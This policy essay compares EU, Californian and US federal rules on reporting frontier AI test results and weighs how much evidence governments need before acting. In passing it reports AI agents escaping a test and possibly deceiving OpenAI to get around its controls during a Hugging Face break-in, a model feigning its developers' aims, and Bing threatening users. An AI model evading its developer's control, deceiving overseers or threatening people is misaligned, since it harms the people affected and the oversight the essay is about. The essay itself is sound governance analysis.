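The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

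A company must also tell the Commission about such a model within two weeks of knowing that it will reach the Act's threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The notice must show that the model qualifies, but it doesn't have to include test results.

The rules on test results are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The others must show that they comply in another adequate way.

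Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories must send to the AI Office. The main document is a Model Report, due by the time the company puts the model on the market. It must contain:

- all relevant test results, with the elicitation methods and any comparison with human performance
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
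- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any available reports from outside testers.

An official with this report could check most of the early steps between a test score and a real danger.

The Commission can request documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can test a model itself and ask for access, including to source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

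#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary about risks from their own use of their models.

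SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Hacking counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that made criminals much better at hacking could therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage they did.

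The definition also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is close to the internet-only comparison in the better biology studies. A company can't use the exemption just because rival models give the same answer. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on a comparison with other models.

#### The US federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after backing away from an expected order in May, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft included a request for access to models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico.

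The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model before the public does, although some reports described the period as 30 days before public release. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

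According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has separate voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical threats. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026.

The executive order provides for access to models but doesn't mention companies' own test results. Officials can run their own tests, so they don't have to trust a company's account, but in 30 days they may miss something the company's staff found over several months.

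| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | US federal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies whose models pose systemic risk | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Companies that volunteer |
| What they provide | Full test results, reasons for accepting the risk, serious incidents | Summaries of risk assessments, critical safety incidents | Access to the model |
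| To whom | AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies |
| How soon | Results by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the order, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Who can see it | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary for dealing with the risks | Everyone can see release summaries, with redactions; other reports are confidential | Officials |
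| What the authority can do | Demand information, test the model, seek its restriction or recall, impose fines | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Nothing under the order if a company declines |

The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million for one violation.

### One result under all three sets of rules

Suppose an American company's testers find that its new model can take over a simulated corporate network without human help, which crosses the company's own cyber threshold. The company plans to release the model publicly in 30 days and to give it to American security firms for defensive work 10 days before the public release. The company is large enough to be covered by SB 53 and has signed the EU's Code.

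The AI Office probably knows that the model exists. It may also have a forecast, because the Code requires companies to estimate when they will reach their next level of risk. But the company doesn't have to report the test result until release day. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office might therefore not see the detailed results until about seven weeks after the company's testers did, and about three weeks after the model's release.

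California's deadline is earlier because giving the model to the security firms for use counts as deploying it. The company must therefore publish its summary 10 days before the public release. State officials can read it on the company's website like anyone else, and the company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Crossing a threshold isn't a "critical safety incident", so the 15-day deadline for reporting those incidents doesn't apply.

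The company does not have to tell anyone in the federal government. But if it takes part in the voluntary framework, officials could get the model 40 days before the public release, 30 days before the security firms get it, and 10 days before the company's own testers get their result.

The company might also change its plans after seeing the result:

| What the company does | EU | California | US federal government |
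|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model on schedule | Full results to the AI Office by release day, or up to three weeks later with an interim report | Public summary when the security firms get the model | No duty to report |
| Keeps it for its own staff | Probably no Model Report | Confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use | No duty to report |
| Stops work on it | Probably no Model Report | No duty to report the result | No duty to report |

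The second row matters most, because a model can be dangerous without ever going on sale, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### How the duties have worked so far

#### Brussels asks questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in these matters. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dated the requests to 1 September and reported that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

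The Commission then took a tougher tone in public. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

It isn't certain that the Act covers the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the Commission expects companies to notify it of models they are still developing, and the Code covers a model's whole life, including development.

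Even if the Code had clearly applied, it wouldn't have made the Hugging Face news public sooner. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, so its report would have been due on 24 July, three days after OpenAI told the public. The deadline also doesn't help with warning signs that a company misses, as OpenAI did in May. The Code would have helped more with explaining the incident, because it requires a root cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

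*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Either the companies' earlier reports lacked detail or the duty to report didn't cover everything the Commission wanted to know. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model under these rules. It says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, with formal powers in reserve.

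Staffing may also limit what the EU AI Office can do. Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The group recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

#### Confidential reports in the United States

It is hard to judge how well the duties California imposes work, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of these reports, without company names.

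The state's definition of a critical safety incident is uncertain enough that a lawyer could argue either side of whether the Hugging Face break-in meets it. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in would count only if the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

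SB 53 might not last in its present form, because federal law overrides it wherever the two conflict. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, described bipartisan draft legislation in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If those laws included SB 53 and Congress didn't replace it with a federal reporting duty, American companies would have fewer obligations than they do now.

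Officials restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, despite reportedly knowing about the release beforehand. This is an awkward precedent for the federal arrangements, because a company that volunteers information has no assurance that officials will raise their objections before launch. Outsiders can't judge how well the voluntary framework has worked since then, because the White House had not published it as of September.

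### Companies write their own thresholds

Both the EU and California rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve their frameworks considerably by adopting one another's practices.

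The most serious weakness for governments was vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable test. Companies also avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording limits what regulators can verify. In the invented case, a company with a vague enough threshold could decide that its model had not crossed it.

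The scores measure what companies put in writing, and some companies may do more in practice. The scores also date from December 2025, before SB 53's first year and before the EU could enforce its rules.

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so it has a legal reason to make vague promises instead of precise ones. But the penalty could also make voluntary promises more reliable. If a company committed in its framework to giving CAISI its test results before every release, California's attorney general could sue it for failing to do so. By contrast, when Anthropic promised in June to give the federal government earlier access to its models, the most visible sanction for breaking that promise was the threat of renewed export controls.

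### Proposals for stronger duties

Some proposals would make it easier to check what companies report. Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Martino Lena argues that access isn't enough, because companies also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification that makes those choices visible without dictating them. Uuk describes an open letter, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

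US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reported that penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $7.5 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Dario Amodei proposed further measures in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would partly close the gap for unreleased models, because evaluators would have time to examine a model before its developer relied on it for important work.

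In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies support rules that only they can afford to follow. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and outside testing could favour established firms if a shortage of qualified testers forces newcomers to wait.

California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, and the EU's Code lets smaller firms send less detailed reports. But a company's revenue doesn't reliably show how dangerous its models are. A new lab with billions in investment and almost no revenue could train a very capable model and avoid most of SB 53's requirements.

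The objection is much weaker against a duty to hand over results that a company already has. Regulators could require companies to tell them within five days when a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, whether or not they plan to release it. This would cover all three outcomes in the invented case at little cost to a small firm. But the requirement would give companies a reason to set high thresholds or delay their tests, so regulators would need to set the thresholds and testing dates themselves.

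## How much evidence governments should have before acting

Officials who have a company's test results must still decide whether those results justify acting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a danger it could have reduced.

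The report itself soon went out of date. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it couldn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which had prompted governments to warn banks by April.

Governments that wait for more evidence may not get it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of what they know private, and that tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders can repeat the work. Major laws also take years to draft and implement, so a government that starts only when the evidence is conclusive will face a further delay.

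The report makes no policy recommendations. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper, who have drawn quite different conclusions about what governments should do.

### The case against acting on speculation

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past events and no reliable theory, so they have to guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median for people with a strong forecasting record was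 0.38%, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A good track record doesn't show whose estimate of a very small risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a standard scoring method, it would still take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

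Their best argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification, and a forecaster's hunch isn't a justification that every reasonable person has to accept. They recommended policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They rejected restrictions on AI development, which they thought would probably increase the risk.

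One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This is a fair objection to confidence about the effects of restrictions, but it doesn't answer the demand for a justification.

The essay is about extinction forecasts, which are much weaker evidence than most of the tests governments have used. Others can check how AISI ran a cyber range or how Active Site ran its laboratory trial. The criticism applies better to Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast about AI and biological weapons, which the public had little way to check.

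### The case against waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting favours inaction. The available evidence isn't a fair sample of the dangers, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. There may also be little evidence of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. For example, the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

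Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is suggestive, but the warnings about tobacco turned out to be right. People also ask for more evidence about dangers that turn out to be small, so the request alone doesn't show bad faith. Casper and colleagues themselves warned against treating everyone who wants evidence-based policy as a single group.

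Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

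They listed 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In their table for February 2025, the EU has nine fully in place and Britain has one, its AI testing institute.

Critics worry that paperwork will burden companies and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also argue that any stricter rules will follow because the new information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer for large developers, but a small company may not have made such promises and may have nobody to do the paperwork.

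The two sides are closest on reporting duties. A low-cost reporting duty would nearly pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since it would do little harm if the risk were negligible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also asks policymakers to set up more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". California took roughly this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, saying that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and a year later the state adopted reporting duties in SB 53 instead.

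The disagreement about restrictions is harder to resolve, because it depends on what a restriction costs and whether the government can undo it.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that a test suggests a new model could help criminals commit a certain kind of fraud. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the model will cause £200 million of damage a month until someone restricts it. A restriction would prevent all the damage but cost legitimate users £10 million a month. A better study will settle the question in six months. These are the expected costs over five years:

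| Decision | Calculation in £ million | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now, and lift the restriction if the study finds no danger | 6 × 10 + 0.1 × 54 × 10 | £114 million |
| Wait for the study, and restrict only if it finds a danger | 0.1 × (6 × 200 + 54 × 10) | £174 million |
| Restrict now under a law that will stay in force for five years | 60 × 10 | £600 million |
| Let the developer publish the model's weights now | 0.1 × 60 × 200 | £1,200 million |

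The temporary restriction is the best choice here, even though it has a 90% chance of proving unnecessary. If the government couldn't lift the restriction, waiting would be much better than acting. Publishing the weights is the worst choice because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall them, so the study's result would come too late to help.

The cost of delay matters just as much. If the damage were £50 million a month instead of £200 million, waiting would cost £84 million and become the best choice.

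Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 10% came from. The official can check how much it matters by finding the probability at which each decision changes:

- A temporary restriction is better than waiting if the chance of danger is above 5%.
- The five-year law is better than waiting only if the chance is above about 34%.
- Holding back the weights is better than publishing them if the chance is above about 0.5%.

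An official who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 10% can therefore still decide whether to restrict the release of a model's weights. But the official would need a better estimate to decide whether to restrict a model that stays on the company's servers, so that estimate would be worth paying for.

The same numbers support Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules. If a reporting duty cost £2 million and gave researchers enough information to finish the study in two months, the expected cost of waiting would fall from £174 million to £100 million, and the cost of the temporary restriction would fall from £114 million to £80 million.

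The example assumes that the study is always right and that the government would lift an unnecessary restriction. Officials may be reluctant to lift one, because people will blame them if something then goes wrong. An expiry date would help, since officials would have to justify keeping the restriction rather than removing it.

### Deciding the response in advance

An if-then commitment sets the response to a test result before anyone knows the result. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator names a "tripwire capability", such as giving a novice meaningful help with a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that capability, the developer must have certain protections in place. This avoids imposing expensive protections on models that don't need them.

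#### Badly chosen thresholds

In 2023, a government might reasonably have decided to impose strict measures once a model outscored expert virologists on a written test. Models did so in 2025, but Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure. The government would have had to impose those measures on weak evidence or abandon its rule.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, makes the opposite complaint. It lists warning signs that might have triggered a pause under a hypothetical commitment from 2020, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause. People may have become used to behaviour that should still alarm them, or they may have learned that some of the signs were poor measures of danger. It is hard to tell which, because nobody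 wrote down in 2020 why each sign mattered. A government that sets a threshold should record its reasons, so that a later government can tell whether new evidence has undermined them.

#### Pressure to reinterpret the result

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a prominent early set of if-then commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, does not include the commitment to pause.

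*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives two of the company's reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while competitors continued, less responsible developers might take the lead. It also acknowledged that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

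Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, advocated the change. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he now considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

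Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but they also show why a voluntary commitment is weakest when keeping it would most disadvantage the company. Version 3.0 provides for published risk reports and outside review, which may make the company's judgements easier to check but don't replace the promise to stop.

OpenAI's policy raises a similar problem. In February, Bengio and colleagues summarised the policy as requiring OpenAI to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until its protections met a specified standard. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and launched it with tighter safeguards. The launch may have complied with the policy, if the safeguards met the standard. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate such decisions before release.

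A law could remove some of this pressure by applying the same threshold to every company in a country, though not to foreign competitors.

### Presenting a finding to officials

RAND's Wei advised evaluators to choose capabilities that policymakers care about and can do something about. A briefing should connect the result to a specific route to harm, a risk threshold and an available policy, such as export controls. It should be short, since a policymaker may spend only a minute on it. He warned about the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model seems only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the small increases add up to a large one.

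This is good advice for getting officials to act, but it can bias what they see. Wei said evaluators might choose capabilities because they fit policymakers' existing concerns, even if those capabilities aren't the most worrying in isolation. A danger that belongs to no department and has no obvious remedy could then go untested. Evaluators could reduce this bias by listing the serious risks they left out.

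McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Besides basic test conditions, it covers several things that a short briefing is likely to omit:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the testers decided this beforehand
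- how people performed on the same test, or why that comparison isn't possible
- how long the testers had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving these out of the public report and showing them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which would add a statement to the report. The checklist measures only how well a company describes its test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

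### Seven questions for a briefing note

Imagine that a health minister receives this note: "An independent laboratory found that a new AI model scored 62% on a test of practical virology, compared with 30% for human experts. It could enable novices to make a dangerous virus. We recommend blocking its release for a year." The developer plans to release the model in two months. An official asks seven questions before the minister decides:

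| Question | Answer in the note | What the official finds out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers measure, and under what conditions? | A score of 62% | 100 written questions, answered once each with safeguards off; the 95% interval is 52–71% |
| What did they compare it with? | Human experts | A model already on sale scored 57%, and the best model 18 months ago scored 25% |
| Which steps between the result and the harm are untested? | None mentioned | Whether novices could use the advice in a laboratory or get past the safeguards |
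| What result would have changed the conclusion? | None mentioned | The testers hadn't decided |
| Who paid for the test and chose what to report? | "An independent laboratory" | A firm that sells safety tests ran four and reported the most alarming |
| What could the government do, at what cost, and could it undo it? | A one-year block | It could also ask the developer to keep strict biology filters on, which is cheap and easy to reverse |
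| What would officials learn by waiting? | Nothing mentioned | A test of the safeguards will finish in three weeks |

The evidence doesn't support the one-year block. A model with almost the same score is already on sale, and the five-point difference is well within the margin of error. Waiting three weeks for the safeguards test has little downside, because the developer won't release the model before then.

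The official also found that the best available score rose from 25% to 57% in 18 months. This is the gradual change Wei warned about, and it is more important than the note's main claim. A better note to the minister would read: "Models now give much better written advice on virology than they did 18 months ago, but nobody has tested whether novices can use it. We recommend asking the developer to keep its biology filters on, obtaining all four test results, and funding a laboratory trial." That recommendation would still be reasonable if the danger turned out to be small.

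### Who pays for the evidence and selects it

Companies have reason to make their models seem safe to regulators, who might block a release, and powerful to customers and investors. They may also avoid recording problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone sue them, and note that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A legal duty to document risks would give companies less reason to stay silent.

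Researchers who argue about the rules can have interests too. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies, which the article didn't disclose. These ties don't make the article's argument wrong, but readers needed to know about them.

Testing firms gain when governments require more tests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about this. Several of its authors work for the testing firm Irregular, and the paper states that some of its recommendations could expand the market for the firm's services. RAND gave the paper's reviewers this disclosure before they began and asked them to check whether the method favoured the authors' interests and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Governments could ask anyone who reviews a test for them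 to make the same checks.

Advocates choose evidence for its effect on an audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and extinction the least. It recommended campaigning on everyday concerns to build support for regulation. It also considered vivid stories of present-day harm useful for raising the issue's profile, "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners are entitled to look for persuasive messages, but officials shouldn't judge how common a harm is by how often they hear about it.

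Government agencies have their own missions, such as promoting American AI standards at CAISI and codebreaking at the NSA. AISI sells nothing, but it has more influence and a stronger claim to funding when models look dangerous. RAND's AI testing centres take no money from industry, according to Wei, though they aim to affect policy.

Nobody in this field is entirely disinterested, so officials should give extra weight to findings that go against the interests of whoever reports them. One example is CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests. For an expensive decision, officials could also ask two organisations that would prefer different answers to agree on a test before either sees the results.
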